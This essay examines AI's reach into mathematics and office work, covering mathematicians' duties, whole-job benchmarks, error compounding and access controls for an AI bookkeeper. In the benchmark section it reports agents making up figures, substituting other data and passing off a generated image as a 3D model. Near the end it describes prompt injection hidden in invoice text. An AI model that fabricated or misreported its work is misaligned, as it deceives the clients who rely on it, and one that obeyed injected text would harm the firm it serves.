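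AI comes closer to being *drop-in capable* at proof than at any office job discussed so far, because proof requires so little of what makes those jobs hard. A precise statement fully specifies what the user wants. The model doesn't have to work out unwritten rules, deal with missing records, or remember events from months earlier. In the Erdős test, a general model solved two open problems on a budget that a university department could afford.

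A department can't tell beforehand which problems a model will solve, and it may not be able to get the model. Alpöge used an internal Claude, the Erdős test used Astra before its release, and OpenAI did not release the model it used for its October manuscripts. These systems may need little adaptation, but most mathematicians couldn't have reproduced the results with the models on sale when they appeared. The Jacobian counterexample is an exception because it came from Claude Fable, which Anthropic sells.

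A few projects already use automated proof. In Tau Ceti, which Lean FRO runs, mathematicians choose the targets, AI agents write the proofs, and AI reviewers judge every contribution before it enters the library. Axiom Math's agents found some of their own tasks while translating the Stacks Project, but they were formalising results that people had already proved. Neither project shows how most mathematicians work, and the graduate student Vasiliy Neckrasov still uses AI only as an assistant.

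## The parts of a mathematician's job other than proof

O*NET OnLine's *Mathematicians*, an entry in the US government's occupational database, lists twelve tasks, none of which mentions proof by name. The tasks include extending knowledge in fields such as algebra and geometry and exploring what follows from a set of assumptions, both of which involve proof. They also include mentoring others, publishing papers, building models for business and engineering, and designing or breaking codes.

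### Who pays mathematicians

Few Americans are officially classed as mathematicians. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Mathematicians and Statisticians* counts about 2,400 in 2024, half of them in the federal government and 17% at state universities. The bureau counts professors separately, as teachers. Its *Postsecondary Teachers* lists 57,100 college and university teachers of mathematical subjects in 2025, about 24 for every official mathematician. That figure includes teachers of statistics and many people who mainly teach.

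O*NET OnLine's *Mathematical Science Teachers, Postsecondary* lists 23 tasks for the occupation. Only one is to do research and publish it, though a few others support research, such as writing grant proposals and supervising students' projects. Most of the rest involve teaching courses and running a department, including lectures, exams, timetables and committees. The list doesn't include how long each task takes, and a professor at a research university may well spend more time on research than on all committee work.

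Teaching probably also pays for much of the research. Washington University in St. Louis' *What Happens to Mathematicians When AI Can Do the Math?* argues that most mathematics departments justify their size by teaching other departments' students, such as calculus to engineers and statistics to future doctors. It gives no budget figures. If it is right, an AI tutor that drew engineers away from calculus classes could eliminate more mathematicians' jobs than an AI that proved theorems.

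### Choosing problems and building theories

Before anyone can prove a theorem, somebody has to think of a statement worth proving. Washington University in St. Louis calls this judgement "taste" and gives the example of David Hilbert, who in 1900 listed 23 open problems, several of which shaped research for decades. It claims that AI systems tend to find results that are correct but uninteresting, and that taste will be the last mathematical skill to be automated. These claims are opinions unsupported by measurements.

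People chose the problems in the best-known AI results of 2026, but some put little thought into the choice. The Washington Post's *This may be the first academic profession to see its work* describes how Dmitry Rybin, a start-up founder, asked ChatGPT to "do a breakthrough" on a hypothesis about network flows and kept prodding it until it found a counterexample. Months before Alpöge's proof, another Anthropic employee told Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann Hypothesis. After repeated encouragement, Claude produced a new result on a related problem that nobody seems to have set it.

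Theory-building means finding the definitions that make a subject manageable. Bessis says the hard part of his second-best theorem was sensing that something like it should be true and inventing a framework in which he could state it easily. He also quotes Peter Scholze, who spent several months, or perhaps a year, naming one of his concepts and then two or three more years finding the right definition.

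*No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (Schneier, 2026) sorts the AI results up to August into two kinds: counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove, and applications of a known technique from one field to another where experts hadn't thought of using it. None involved a substantial new theory. One of OpenAI's summer results, an example of a non-sofic group (an infinite structure that no finite structure can approximate), fits this description. It bridged the gap between two papers by Gábor Kun and Andreas Thom, who quickly simplified the result and built on it. Thom told The Washington Post that the new concepts had come from people working through the proof, so "it's not yet the AI that does it".

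Judging by Alpöge's account, the November Riemann proof also belongs in Schneier's second group, though nobody yet understands it well enough to rule out that it contains a new theory.

### Explaining and refereeing

AI systems are still bad at explaining their own proofs. Melanie Matchett Wood of Harvard, who helped write a version of OpenAI's disproof of the unit-distance conjecture for human readers, told The Washington Post that the best models explain the easy steps at length and the hard ones too briefly. She thinks they can't identify which steps are hard.

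Daniel Litt noticed something similar in First Proof, a set of ten research questions that eleven mathematicians published in February 2026 as a challenge to AI. Bessis quotes Litt's estimate that all the attempts together solved six to eight of the questions. Many of the correct solutions were so badly written that the main idea was hard to find. Mathematicians solving the same problems had often invented useful new terms, but the models usually hadn't.

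Models explain older mathematics much better than new proofs, possibly because people have already written good explanations of the older results. The most common use of AI among the mathematicians Understanding AI interviewed was learning about techniques from unfamiliar fields. Neckrasov said he would once have had to read a 500-page textbook without knowing whether any of it applied to his problem.

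Somebody also has to fit a correct proof into the rest of mathematics. The mathematician Alex Kontorovich calls this *canonization*, which means turning a one-off formal proof into general definitions and results that others can reuse. Early in 2026 the start-up Math Inc produced a 200,000-line formal version of Maryna Viazovska's prize-winning work on packing spheres in 8 and 24 dimensions. The Mathlib community had been working on a formal version for years. According to Bessis, Math Inc took the credit for being first, which left nobody much reason to turn its code into usable mathematics. He rated the AI models' ability to do canonization as barely above zero.

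Neither official task list mentions refereeing, although journals depend on it. A referee judges whether a paper is correct, new, important and readable. A formal proof settles most of the question of correctness, but somebody has to supply one. OpenAI didn't know which of its First Proof solutions were right, and mathematicians including Litt checked them without pay. Lean can't check whether a result is new, but AI could help referees a good deal with this. Two of the ten First Proof problems turned out to have solutions in the literature, and most of the models found them. Judging importance is closer to taste. When Jacob Tsimerman of the University of Toronto said he would have accepted the unit-distance disproof in any journal, he was relying on a sense of what other mathematicians cared about.

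### Teaching, supervising and advising industry

David Manderscheid of the University of Tennessee writes in CNA's *From solving to ‘digesting’* that AI can now do any standard mathematics homework. He suggests that teachers switch to oral exams and class presentations. Ashvin Swaminathan, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard whom Bessis quotes, has seen fewer students come to his office hours or ask for tutoring. He has also seen students do very well on homework but far worse in exams. This is one teacher's impression, but it suggests that AI is replacing the help students used to ask for without teaching them as much.

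Mathematicians also supervise doctoral students, and a good supervisor gives each one a problem they can solve and will learn from. Manderscheid says AI can now solve many of the problems that used to become dissertations. If an AI solves such a problem instead of a student, mathematicians still get the theorem, but no student learns from proving it. Supervisors could also use AI to check in advance that a problem has a solution within a student's reach.

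Work for industry and government often begins with a vague need. Manderscheid gives the example of compressed sensing, a method from the mid-2000s that lets a hospital scanner build an image from far fewer measurements. Patients once had to lie still for half an hour or more, which most young children couldn't do without sedation. A mathematician, some statisticians and an electrical engineer developed the method together. Manderscheid thinks AI could have sped up their work but would not have identified which questions to ask. This is difficult to test now because every current model has been trained on text about compressed sensing.

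Some applied work comes with a precise question. One example is analysing encryption, which O*NET OnLine lists among a mathematician's tasks. Schneier notes that in July Anthropic published two results that AI had found in academic cryptanalysis, the study of how to break codes.

### How much time would automated proof save?

Imagine a professor who works 50 hours a week. The shares below are illustrative, not measured.

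| Duty | Share of time | Hours now | Hours if AI finds all the proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 40% | 20 | 20 |
| Service, such as committees and refereeing | 20% | 10 | 10 |
| Searching for proofs | 20% | 10 | 0 |
| Other research | 20% | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100% | 50 | 40 |

The same work now takes 40 hours. If she fills the week again with the same mixture of duties, her output rises by a factor of at most

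1 / (1 − 0.2) = 1.25

Put differently, 40 professors could do what 50 did before, provided that each of them taught a quarter more.

AI proofs also create work. If reading and rewriting them took half of the time saved, the speedup factor would fall to 1 / (1 − 0.1), or about 1.11.

The calculation assumes that more output requires more of every duty, in the old proportions. That assumption fails if only a lack of proofs was limiting the professor's output. Suppose she already has many good questions and can write up an answer in an hour. With AI, she might publish ten times as many theorems without teaching any less. In an intermediate case, her teaching and service stay fixed, all ten free hours go to other research, and her research output can double.

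The effect of automated proof depends on what the profession is short of. Someone who thinks mathematics exists to produce theorems will expect a much larger effect than someone who thinks it exists to produce understanding.

### What the work is for

In a 1994 essay that Understanding AI quotes, William Thurston argued that mathematicians find ways for people to understand and think about mathematics. He learned this after proving a string of striking theorems early in his career about foliations, which divide a space into layers. He explained the ideas behind the theorems much less well, and other mathematicians left the subject until it died out. He had thought people wanted answers, but they also wanted to understand. The mathematician Timothy Gowers fears that AI could have the same effect on nearly all of mathematics, leaving a vast literature that no community of experts understands.

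But mathematicians left the field after Thurston proved his theorems partly because he explained them badly. An AI that could answer any question about its proof might attract people to a subject. Wood's experience suggests that models can't yet do this for new results, but Thurston's argument doesn't imply that they never will.

Terence Tao told the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026 that mathematicians had always had several goals and had rarely needed to choose among them. Solving a hard problem also improved people's understanding and built a community around it. With AI, mathematicians can pursue one goal at the expense of the others. Tao said, four months before the Riemann proof, that mathematicians were very close to having a major result that was proved and verified but that no human could explain.

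The goals may align again if people come to understand AI proofs quickly, as Kun and Thom did with the non-sofic group. Bessis doubts that they will have a reason to. In what he calls the theorem economy, mathematicians earned jobs and status by proving theorems, because a big theorem was so hard to prove without a new idea that its proof was evidence of one. G. H. Hardy even called explaining other people's work a job for "second-rate minds". With AI, a proof is no longer evidence of a new idea, so Bessis wants the profession to reward concepts and explanations openly.

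Months before his announcement, Alpöge imagined an AI lab spending billions of dollars on the Riemann Hypothesis and producing a two-million-line proof that nobody could read. He didn't expect that exact scenario, but the real proof was more than eight times as long as the one he imagined.

Bessis partly acknowledges a drawback of his remedy. A hiring committee can check whether a candidate has proved a conjecture, but it has no such test for a good definition, and he credits the old system with limiting favouritism.

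Litt grants AI far more in a thought experiment quoted by Understanding AI. He imagines a library with a proof of every theorem and excellent guides who can find and explain them. Mathematicians would be thrilled, he writes, and would immediately start asking questions and working until they understood the answers. This answers the objection that AI will one day explain mathematics well, since the library already has excellent guides. However, the library's visitors are more like students than employees, and nobody in the story has a reason to pay them. Litt shares this worry. In August he gave a talk called "The End of Mathematics" to about 40 mathematicians at OpenAI's offices, describing a future in which AI produces so much research that there is little incentive to keep human experts. The Washington Post reports that he considers this extreme outcome unlikely.

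### Will AI learn the rest of the job?

Tsimerman and Yu Deng of the University of Chicago received the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, at the July congress. At a press conference, a high school reporter asked the prizewinners what they would tell students anxious about AI. Deng expected AI to help mathematicians rather than replace them. He thought people would invent theories and leave the technical details to AI, and would "redefine what are technical details" as it improved.

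Tsimerman, who announced there that he was joining OpenAI's safety team, said he didn't think the profession would survive in its present form. He told Understanding AI the next day that AI would "very shortly" be far better than professional mathematicians at their current work. When the interviewer suggested that AI might never build theories, he answered that people had once said a language model would never do mathematics, and later that it would never do research mathematics.

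One can reply to Tsimerman that AI first gained the abilities that are easiest to score, and that no program can score how interesting a question is or how illuminating a definition is. Progress on proofs may therefore not carry over to posing questions and making definitions. This is a good reply, but it may not always hold. A good definition often shortens many later proofs, and a computer can measure the length of a formal proof, so developers may find a rough way to score at least some theory-building.

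History supports Deng, as Ellenberg pointed out in 2014. But mathematicians can only move on to other problems while machines can't do those too, and AI, unlike a calculator, might learn to choose its own problems. Even if Deng is right about what mathematicians will do, he may be wrong about how many of them universities will need. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI thinks the evidence so far is consistent with both a ceiling on AI's originality and continued progress towards truly new mathematics.

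Thurston was saying that understanding was the point of mathematics decades before AI could prove anything difficult, so mathematicians didn't invent the idea to save their jobs. They have been slow to act on it, though, given how long they kept hiring people for their theorems. Thurston's precedent is a reply to a sceptic who might say that mathematicians will always call whatever AI can't do the important part. Tao comes close to doing this in an interview that Bessis quotes. He predicted that within a decade AI would be able to do much of what fills mathematicians' time, and that they would then find it hadn't been the most important thing they did.

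### Replaced, or no longer paid?

If a mathematician's product is human understanding, a machine can't supply it by understanding the mathematics in people's place. Bessis points out that people still go to the gym even though industrial robots are far stronger than they are.

This defence covers less of the job than it seems to. Nobody, human or machine, can understand a theory on a mathematician's behalf, but a machine might learn to explain it to engineers or students better than she does. Employers mostly pay for that kind of explanation, or for results they can use.

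The first kind can therefore disappear without being automated in any sense. No AI could serve as a drop-in replacement for it, and adaptation wouldn't help. But a university could stop paying for it, and people would go on doing mathematics in their spare time.

Manderscheid's stronger practical argument for continuing to pay mathematicians is that understanding lets people extend a result to new situations, as the inventors of compressed sensing did. An employer has a reason to pay for that until AI can do it too. He also argues that people can't apply a result if they don't know why it works, which is too strong, since engineers use plenty of theorems whose proofs they have never read. Bessis thinks it would be rational to spend $10 billion of computing on the equations of plasma if that sped up fusion power, even if nobody understood the answer for another century, though he wouldn't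 say the same about the Riemann Hypothesis.

### Signs from 2026

Official projections show little change in employment. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the number of college and university mathematics teachers to grow by 2% between 2025 and 2035, with growth at public institutions depending on state and local budgets. It projects a 1% fall in the number of people officially classified as mathematicians between 2024 and 2034, but it published that figure in August 2025, before the results that alarmed the profession. O*NET OnLine lists 58,900 mathematics teachers for 2024. The count for 2025 was about 3% lower, but a one-year change that small could easily be noise in the estimates.

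AI companies are hiring mathematicians. Tsimerman is the most prominent case. Bessis writes that many younger mathematicians are joining the labs and that he would probably do the same in their place. This hiring draws people out of universities, but it happens because their skills are in demand.

Doctoral students and postdocs have more reason to worry. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon told Understanding AI that mathematicians early in their careers are generally more anxious because they are less established, and Swaminathan questions how long research mathematics will last as a profession outside the most elite institutions. According to Manderscheid, many mathematicians now propose that a PhD require students to solve a problem, digest the solution and explain it to others, including scientists in other fields. Washington University in St. Louis expects serious disruption to begin when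 students stop applying for doctorates, which it thinks may be five to seven years away.

The clearest sign on research funding is still the White House report on "legacy" research institutions, which makes an argument but doesn't cut any budget. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics says demand for mathematicians depends partly on federal funding, so the government could shrink the occupation by cutting that funding, whether or not AI can do the work.

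The profession's main collective response is the Leiden Declaration, which grew out of a September 2025 conference and was published in June 2026. More than 3,000 mathematicians had signed it by August. It lists the values of mathematical research that the signatories want to preserve, the threats to each, and recommendations for individuals, mathematical organisations, policymakers and AI companies. For example, it recommends that researchers who use AI verify their results and cite earlier work properly. Some mathematicians want to go further and avoid AI and the companies that make it. One of the declaration's organisers, Bryna Kra of Northwestern University, told The Washington Post that a proof nobody understands "doesn't become adopted as part of the literature". The signatories can ask mathematicians to do the work of understanding AI proofs, but universities and funders will decide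 whether to pay for it.

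## What tests of whole jobs show about other knowledge work

No program can check a legal memo or a bathroom design the way Lean checks a proof, so researchers often ask experts to compare AI's output with a professional's. The results depend greatly on the work being tested. In February 2026 the best AI system did at least as well as a professional on 74% of the tasks in one test, and on 4% of the projects in another.

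### Tidy tasks

The 74% comes from OpenAI's test *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). It covers 44 occupations, the mostly digital ones with the highest total pay in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a quote for a client from a spreadsheet of prices. The average task takes an expert about seven hours.

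On 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the AI's work with a professional's without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour. The experts may sometimes have guessed, because Grok's work occasionally included the model's name. In the original results, from October 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), Epoch AI's comparison of three tests.

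An AI exactly as good as the professionals would score more than 50%, because ties count in the AI's favour. If they tied 14% of the time, each would win 43% of the comparisons, and the AI would score 57%. GPT-5.2 Pro scored well above that.

In these tasks, however, the request contains all the context, and the AI delivers its work once, with no chance to ask a question. Patwardhan and colleagues left out work that requires a lot of unwritten knowledge, a company's own software or talking to other people. They acknowledge that in real jobs it often takes effort to work out what the task is, and they found that models did worse when the request contained less context.

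In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) used a much larger set of short requests to test whether AI suddenly masters a few tasks at a time or improves gradually at many. Experienced workers gave over 60,000 ratings across more than 6,000 text tasks. The results showed mostly gradual, broad improvement. If that continues, people in office jobs should see AI getting better at their tasks for some time before it does them well.

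### Finished projects

The 4% comes from the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test made up of 240 projects, mostly past jobs from the freelance platform Upwork. The projects include product animations, floor plans, music, web games and data analysis. The freelancers spent an average of 29 hours on each and charged an average of $633, though half the projects took 11.5 hours or less.

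An AI agent receives the brief and the input files and must return finished work. Three evaluators compare it with the freelancer's version and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The share of projects that pass is the *automation rate*. Evaluators agreed with each other 94% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval's experts, probably because most of the AI work was clearly unacceptable.

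On Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the best agent in October 2025, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. It earned only 1.2% of the total fees because it succeeded mainly on cheaper projects. Claude Fable 5 now leads the leaderboard with 15.8%, followed by Claude Opus 4.8 with 8.3% and GPT-5.5 with 6.3%. The leaderboard doesn't include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra, so the best systems available now could probably do better.

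Some of the increase came from a better harness. Brand and Burnham report that the first agents had one hour per project and lacked much of the software they needed. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the newer set-up, in which agents get up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticises their work until it accepts the result or the money runs out. But Claude Opus 4.5 had scored only 4% after the testers extended the time limit and added software, so better models probably explain much of the increase since then.

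Fable 5's score of 15.8% means that it completed 38 of the 240 projects. With a sample of that size, chance alone could move the score by about five percentage points in either direction. The lead over GPT-5.5, which completed 15 projects, is too large to be due to chance, but the leaderboard can't reliably rank models that are a point or two apart.

A client who always tried Fable 5 first, and hired a freelancer when it failed, would save 15.8% of $633, or about $100 per project, before paying for the AI and for somebody to check its work. This assumes that the chance of success doesn't depend on the project's price. The testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 of computing per project, and a client who spent that much would lose money. A client who could predict which projects suit AI would do much better. The early agents succeeded mostly at audio editing, logos and advertisements, written reports,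 collecting data from websites, and interactive charts.

### Simulated workplaces

Some researchers build an imitation of a worker's computer and give the agent a task inside it. APEX-Agents, a test from the company Mercor, has 480 tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. The tasks take experts about two hours on average. The agent has to find the relevant material among duplicate files and half-finished work for other clients. In one task, it has to decide whether a data breach exposed personal data under European law, using a file system that also contains other countries' privacy laws and another client's documents. An AI judge then checks the agent's answer against a list of facts.

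The best score on APEX-Agents was 30% in February 2026. By June, according to Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash had reached 49.6% and Fable 5 45.0%, each with a margin of error of about four points.

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests whether agents can complete long tasks in ordinary software, carrying information from one program to another. The best agent listed by the benchmark company Snorkel AI was built on Claude Opus 5 and completed 44.3% of the test's 108 workflows within 500 steps.

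*Agents' Last Exam* (2026), built with help from more than 250 industry experts, tests agents on over 1,000 tasks in 55 fields, such as laying out a circuit board or finding out why a payment system is failing. A program compares each result with a hidden answer. In June, agents fully passed less than 1% of the hardest tasks on average. In November, the best model, Gemini 4 Carbon, fully passed 45.9% of 122 public tasks, according to Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*. The difference doesn't measure five months of progress, because the June figure is an average over many systems and covers only the hardest tasks.

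With partial credit, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 77.4% on the same tasks. Partly correct work may be more useful on some tasks than on others. A circuit board with most of its connections in place may be a useful start, but a wrong diagnosis of the payment system may waste hours of an engineer's time.

Snorkel AI, which helps fund *Agents' Last Exam*, also runs its own tests, on which scores are often lower. In one that requires insurance decisions from incomplete and scattered evidence, the best model is right 30.5% of the time. In MBABench 2.0, a test on Snorkel's site, agents build financial models in spreadsheets, and GPT-6 Astra has the top score of 15.8%.

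### The same work done by people and by agents

TheAgentCompany, an earlier simulated workplace, is an invented software company with programming tools and websites for sharing files, sending messages and managing projects. A program awards credit at several checkpoints, so researchers can see how far an agent got. Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) used this set-up in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* to compare agents with people. They added writing and design tasks because a software company has little of either.

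Researchers hired 48 freelancers, three for each of 16 tasks, and recorded everything they did on their computers. They also ran four AI agents on every task. The agents and the people shared 83% of their steps and nearly always took them in the same order. But the agents did almost all of the work by writing code, even when designing a logo, while the people used applications such as Excel and PowerPoint.

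The agents' success rates were between 32.5% and 49.5% lower than the people's. On tasks that both completed, the agents took 88% less time. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, compared with $0.94 and $2.39 for the two agents whose costs Wang and colleagues could estimate. These agents ran on models from 2024 and 2025, so their success rates are out of date. Newer agents may still work in the same way, since developers have continued to train models heavily on code.

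A little human help could be enough for an agent to complete a task it had failed alone. In one data analysis, Manus got stuck looking for the right files. When a person found them first, Manus completed the analysis correctly and 69% faster than a person working alone. Simulated workplaces that count the unaided attempt as a failure therefore understate how useful such an agent could be to someone willing to help it.

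The freelancers could use AI themselves. Compared with those who used none, freelancers who used it for single steps worked 24% faster, and those who handed it the whole task worked 18% slower, partly because they had to check and repair the result. This wasn't a controlled experiment. The freelancers chose how to use AI, and less skilled ones may have been more likely to hand over the whole task.

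### Work that runs but that experts reject

The people who maintain software may reject code even when it passes automatic tests. METR, which tests AI models, studied this in 2025 with 18 tasks from open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the automatic tests on 38% of them, but none of the code that METR reviewed was ready to use as it stood. It often lacked documentation or adequate tests of its own, or was hard to maintain. Newer models write much better code, but their scores on automatic tests still don't show whether maintainers would accept it.

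Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, found a similar gap in research. They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers on AI. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, and researchers may judge other people's answers to their own questions harshly. Still, in both cases engineering was no longer the obstacle to an acceptable result.

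### Why the scores differ so much

AI can do 74% of the tasks in GDPval but only 4% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Brand and Burnham point out that both benchmarks supply all the information the AI needs and that neither lets it ask questions, so those features can't explain the difference. GDPval mostly requires research and writing, while the freelance projects mostly require visual or audio work, which models are worse at. The freelance projects also take people about four times as long on average.

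APEX-Agents is a better comparison, since its tasks are closer in subject to GDPval's. In February the best score was 30% on APEX-Agents and 74% on GDPval, even though the APEX-Agents tasks take people less time. Having to search through clutter may account for some of the difference, but Mercor also used AI models to make its tasks harder, and the two benchmarks are scored differently. The clearest evidence that missing context matters is still the experiment by Patwardhan and colleagues, in which models did worse on the same kind of work when given less explanation.

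Finished work also has to be consistent. Mazeika and colleagues found inconsistencies in 14.8% of the agents' deliverables, such as a house that changed its appearance from one view to the next. More than a third of the deliverables were incomplete, including a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. An agent has fewer chances to contradict itself in a test that asks for only a single view or paragraph.

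Clients apply many standards that they would never think to write down. Mazeika and colleagues first tried scoring projects with detailed checklists, but stopped because work could satisfy every item and still look amateurish. Wang and colleagues asked for a company's web page without requesting a phone version. Two of the three freelancers made a page that also worked on phones and tablets, while every agent made one for laptops only. Most clients would notice if the phone version was missing.

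AI agents have more trouble with graphical software designed for people. In the first Remote Labor Index results, GPT-5 completed 1.7% of projects when it worked by typing commands and 0.8% when it used a screen, mouse and keyboard. These numbers are too small to mean much by themselves, but they fit the agents' preference for programming in the study by Wang and colleagues. Those agents also often failed when converting their work from program-friendly formats into Word or PowerPoint files.

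Invented data may be the most serious problem, because it makes bad work look finished. One agent in that study had to copy figures from photographed bills into a spreadsheet. It couldn't read the bills, so it made up plausible numbers without saying so. Another agent had trouble reading the company reports a user had supplied, and used reports it found online instead. More recently, in the Remote Labor Index, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom that was supposed to show the 3D model it had built. The picture actually came from an image generator, and the model was crude and misshapen.

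An evaluator has to open the 3D file to catch that. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to do this kind of checking and adjusted it until it matched human evaluators on older models. The judge then estimated GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9%, nearly three times the rate human evaluators found. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order, so AI judges may be adequate for tracking progress, but they are much less suitable for deciding whether to pay for a piece of work.

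### How small errors add up

A model that rarely makes a mistake can still fail most long jobs. If a job has *n* necessary steps, and the model gets each one right with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

chance of getting the whole job right = *p*ⁿ

| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 82% | 36% | 2% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 82% |

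In a job of 50 steps that must all be right, reducing the error rate per step from 2% to 0.1% raises the success rate from about 36% to about 95%. On a test of single steps, the same improvement raises the score by less than two percentage points. An AI's scores on easy tests can therefore barely change while it becomes far more useful for long jobs.

Real steps are not independent, though, and people who use this formula to argue that AI can't do long jobs usually leave out error correction. If a model gets 98% of steps right and repairs nine out of ten of its errors before they do any harm, its effective success rate per step is 99.8%, and it completes about 90% of 50-step jobs instead of 36%. Human workers also depend on correction. Bookkeepers, for example, often make typing errors and reconcile the accounts to find them.

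Errors also cluster within jobs. If a model misreads the request in 2% of jobs and gets every step of those jobs wrong, but otherwise works perfectly, it gets 98% of steps right and completes 98% of jobs.

How quickly small errors ruin a job therefore depends on how often somebody notices them. Mazeika and colleagues thought many of the early agents' failures happened because the agents couldn't check their own work, especially when checking meant looking at a building plan or playing a game. The Center for AI Safety found that agents tended to overrate their own work and that a separate critic improved the results. A critic can't help much when it misses the same kinds of errors as the agent, and made-up figures are hard to catch when they look plausible.

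### What a 16-hour time horizon means

METR summarises a model's ability by its *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks the model completes at a given success rate. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours at 50% success but only about 3 hours at 80%. The model can therefore seem able to do two days' work or less than half a day's, depending on how much failure the user will accept.

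The two figures also allow a rough check on whether models make fatal errors at a constant rate per hour of work. If they did, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would complete a task of *t* hours with probability 0.5^(t/16). Its 80% horizon would then be about 5 hours, but the reported figure is 3. Since 16 hours is a minimum, the true discrepancy could be larger. Success therefore seems to decline more slowly with task length than it would at a constant error rate. Agents may be repairing some of their errors in long tasks, or some short tasks may be hard for reasons unrelated to their length. The two figures are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

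Even an 80% success rate is too low for much paid work, since a firm can't send out one wrong invoice in five. If errors were equally likely at every point in a task, the 3-hour figure would imply a horizon of about 8 minutes for 99% success. This is an extrapolation, and the real horizon could well be shorter, because success rates rise only slowly as tasks get shorter.

METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. "At least 16 hours" therefore means that Mythos Preview reached the limit of the test, and doesn't indicate how far beyond it the model could go.

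The horizon also shouldn't be applied to every kind of work, because across a mixed set of jobs, the time a job takes a person is a poor guide to whether an AI can do it. The Center for AI Safety sorted the freelance projects by how long they had taken people and found that models did no worse on the longer ones. Models can fail to transcribe music that a professional could transcribe quickly, but they finish some programming and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

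### Which claims the tests bear on

Of these tests, the Remote Labor Index comes closest to measuring *drop-in capability*, because the AI gets a brief and some files and has to deliver finished work, as a freelancer would. Fable 5 could have replaced the freelancer on 38 of the projects, though a client would have had to work out which ones. It was not a drop-in replacement for the freelancers, who have to take on whatever their clients need next. The simulated workplaces test narrower parts of drop-in capability, such as finding the right file or operating several programs.

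GDPval is better evidence of how well AI can assist workers than of whether it can replace them. In its tasks, a person has already chosen the task, gathered the context and explained what is wanted, and will presumably check the result. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that experts could save time and money by letting a model try first and doing the work themselves if they didn't like the result. Brand and Burnham expect that even AI with near-perfect scores on such tests would change jobs more than eliminate them, with people spending more time planning, delegating and checking.

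Success in these tests shows that a piece of work is *automatable after adaptation*. Failure is much weaker evidence that it isn't, since a vendor who spent a year on floor plans might do far better than Fable 5 did. None of the scores shows whether any work is *automated in use*. Clients had already paid people to do the projects in the Remote Labor Index, for example.

None of these tests covers a whole job, because they end when the agent hands in its work. They don't include a client who changes her mind after seeing the first draft, or a colleague who remembers why last year's report left out a subsidiary. Mazeika and colleagues excluded tutoring and project management because those jobs require dealing with clients or a team. They also excluded work whose results take time to appear, such as making a website easier to find through search engines. Researchers have begun to fill some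 of these gaps. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) links professional assignments so that an agent can use what it learned in one to do the next. It also describes ClawMark, a test in which an agent works over several simulated days while the services it uses change.

Comparing an AI system with a new employee over six months would cover much more of the job. But it would be expensive, and because new models come out every few months, the results would be out of date before anyone published them.

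## Access, checking and responsibility

The owner of a building firm would have to give an AI bookkeeper access to the bank account, the ledger and the mail before trying it for six months. A new employee gets the same access through arrangements that firms made for people, and many of those arrangements don't work for software.

### What comes with an employee's login

A new bookkeeper gets a login in her own name. The bank and the accounting program limit what she can do with it, so she might be able to enter a payment that only the owner can release. Both record her actions, so if $4,000 goes to the wrong supplier, the owner can find out who sent it and ask why. She is also answerable for it and could lose her job or, if she stole the money, go to prison.

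The quickest way to give an agent access is to hand it the owner's login. The agent can then do anything the owner can, and the bank's records show the owner making every payment. To give it something closer to an employee's access, somebody has to set up:

- an account of its own at the bank and in each program
- limits that the bank or the ledger enforces, because an instruction not to pay more than $500 works only if the model obeys it
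- a log that the agent can't alter, showing what it read, what it did and which version of the model was running
- a way to stop it and withdraw its access at once
- a named person who reads the log and answers for the agent's actions

The agent also reads mail from strangers, and an invoice could contain text meant to trick an AI into changing a supplier's bank details. Fraudsters fool people with false invoices too, but a trick that works on one copy of an agent will probably work on every copy at every firm that uses it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra resists such attacks, called *prompt injections*, much better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, but some may still succeed.

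The system can still be drop-in capable if a vendor has built these safeguards into the product.

### A staged rollout for a bookkeeper

Firms usually widen a new employee's permissions gradually, and they can do the same with an agent. The building firm might use five stages:

1. *Test copy.* The agent works on a copy of last year's books, with no connection to the bank or to outside mail. The owner already knows the right answers and can plant errors, including a fraud, which a real year may not contain. The agent passes if its accounts match the finished ones and it either finds the planted errors or reports that something looks wrong.
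2. *Read-only.* The agent sees the live accounts and lists what it would do, while the human bookkeeper carries on as usual. It passes if the two agree over several month-ends and somebody can explain each difference. Some of the differences will be her mistakes.
3. *Drafts for approval.* The agent prepares entries, invoices and payments, and a person approves each one. The evidence is how often that person has to change something, and how much harm the uncorrected version would have done.
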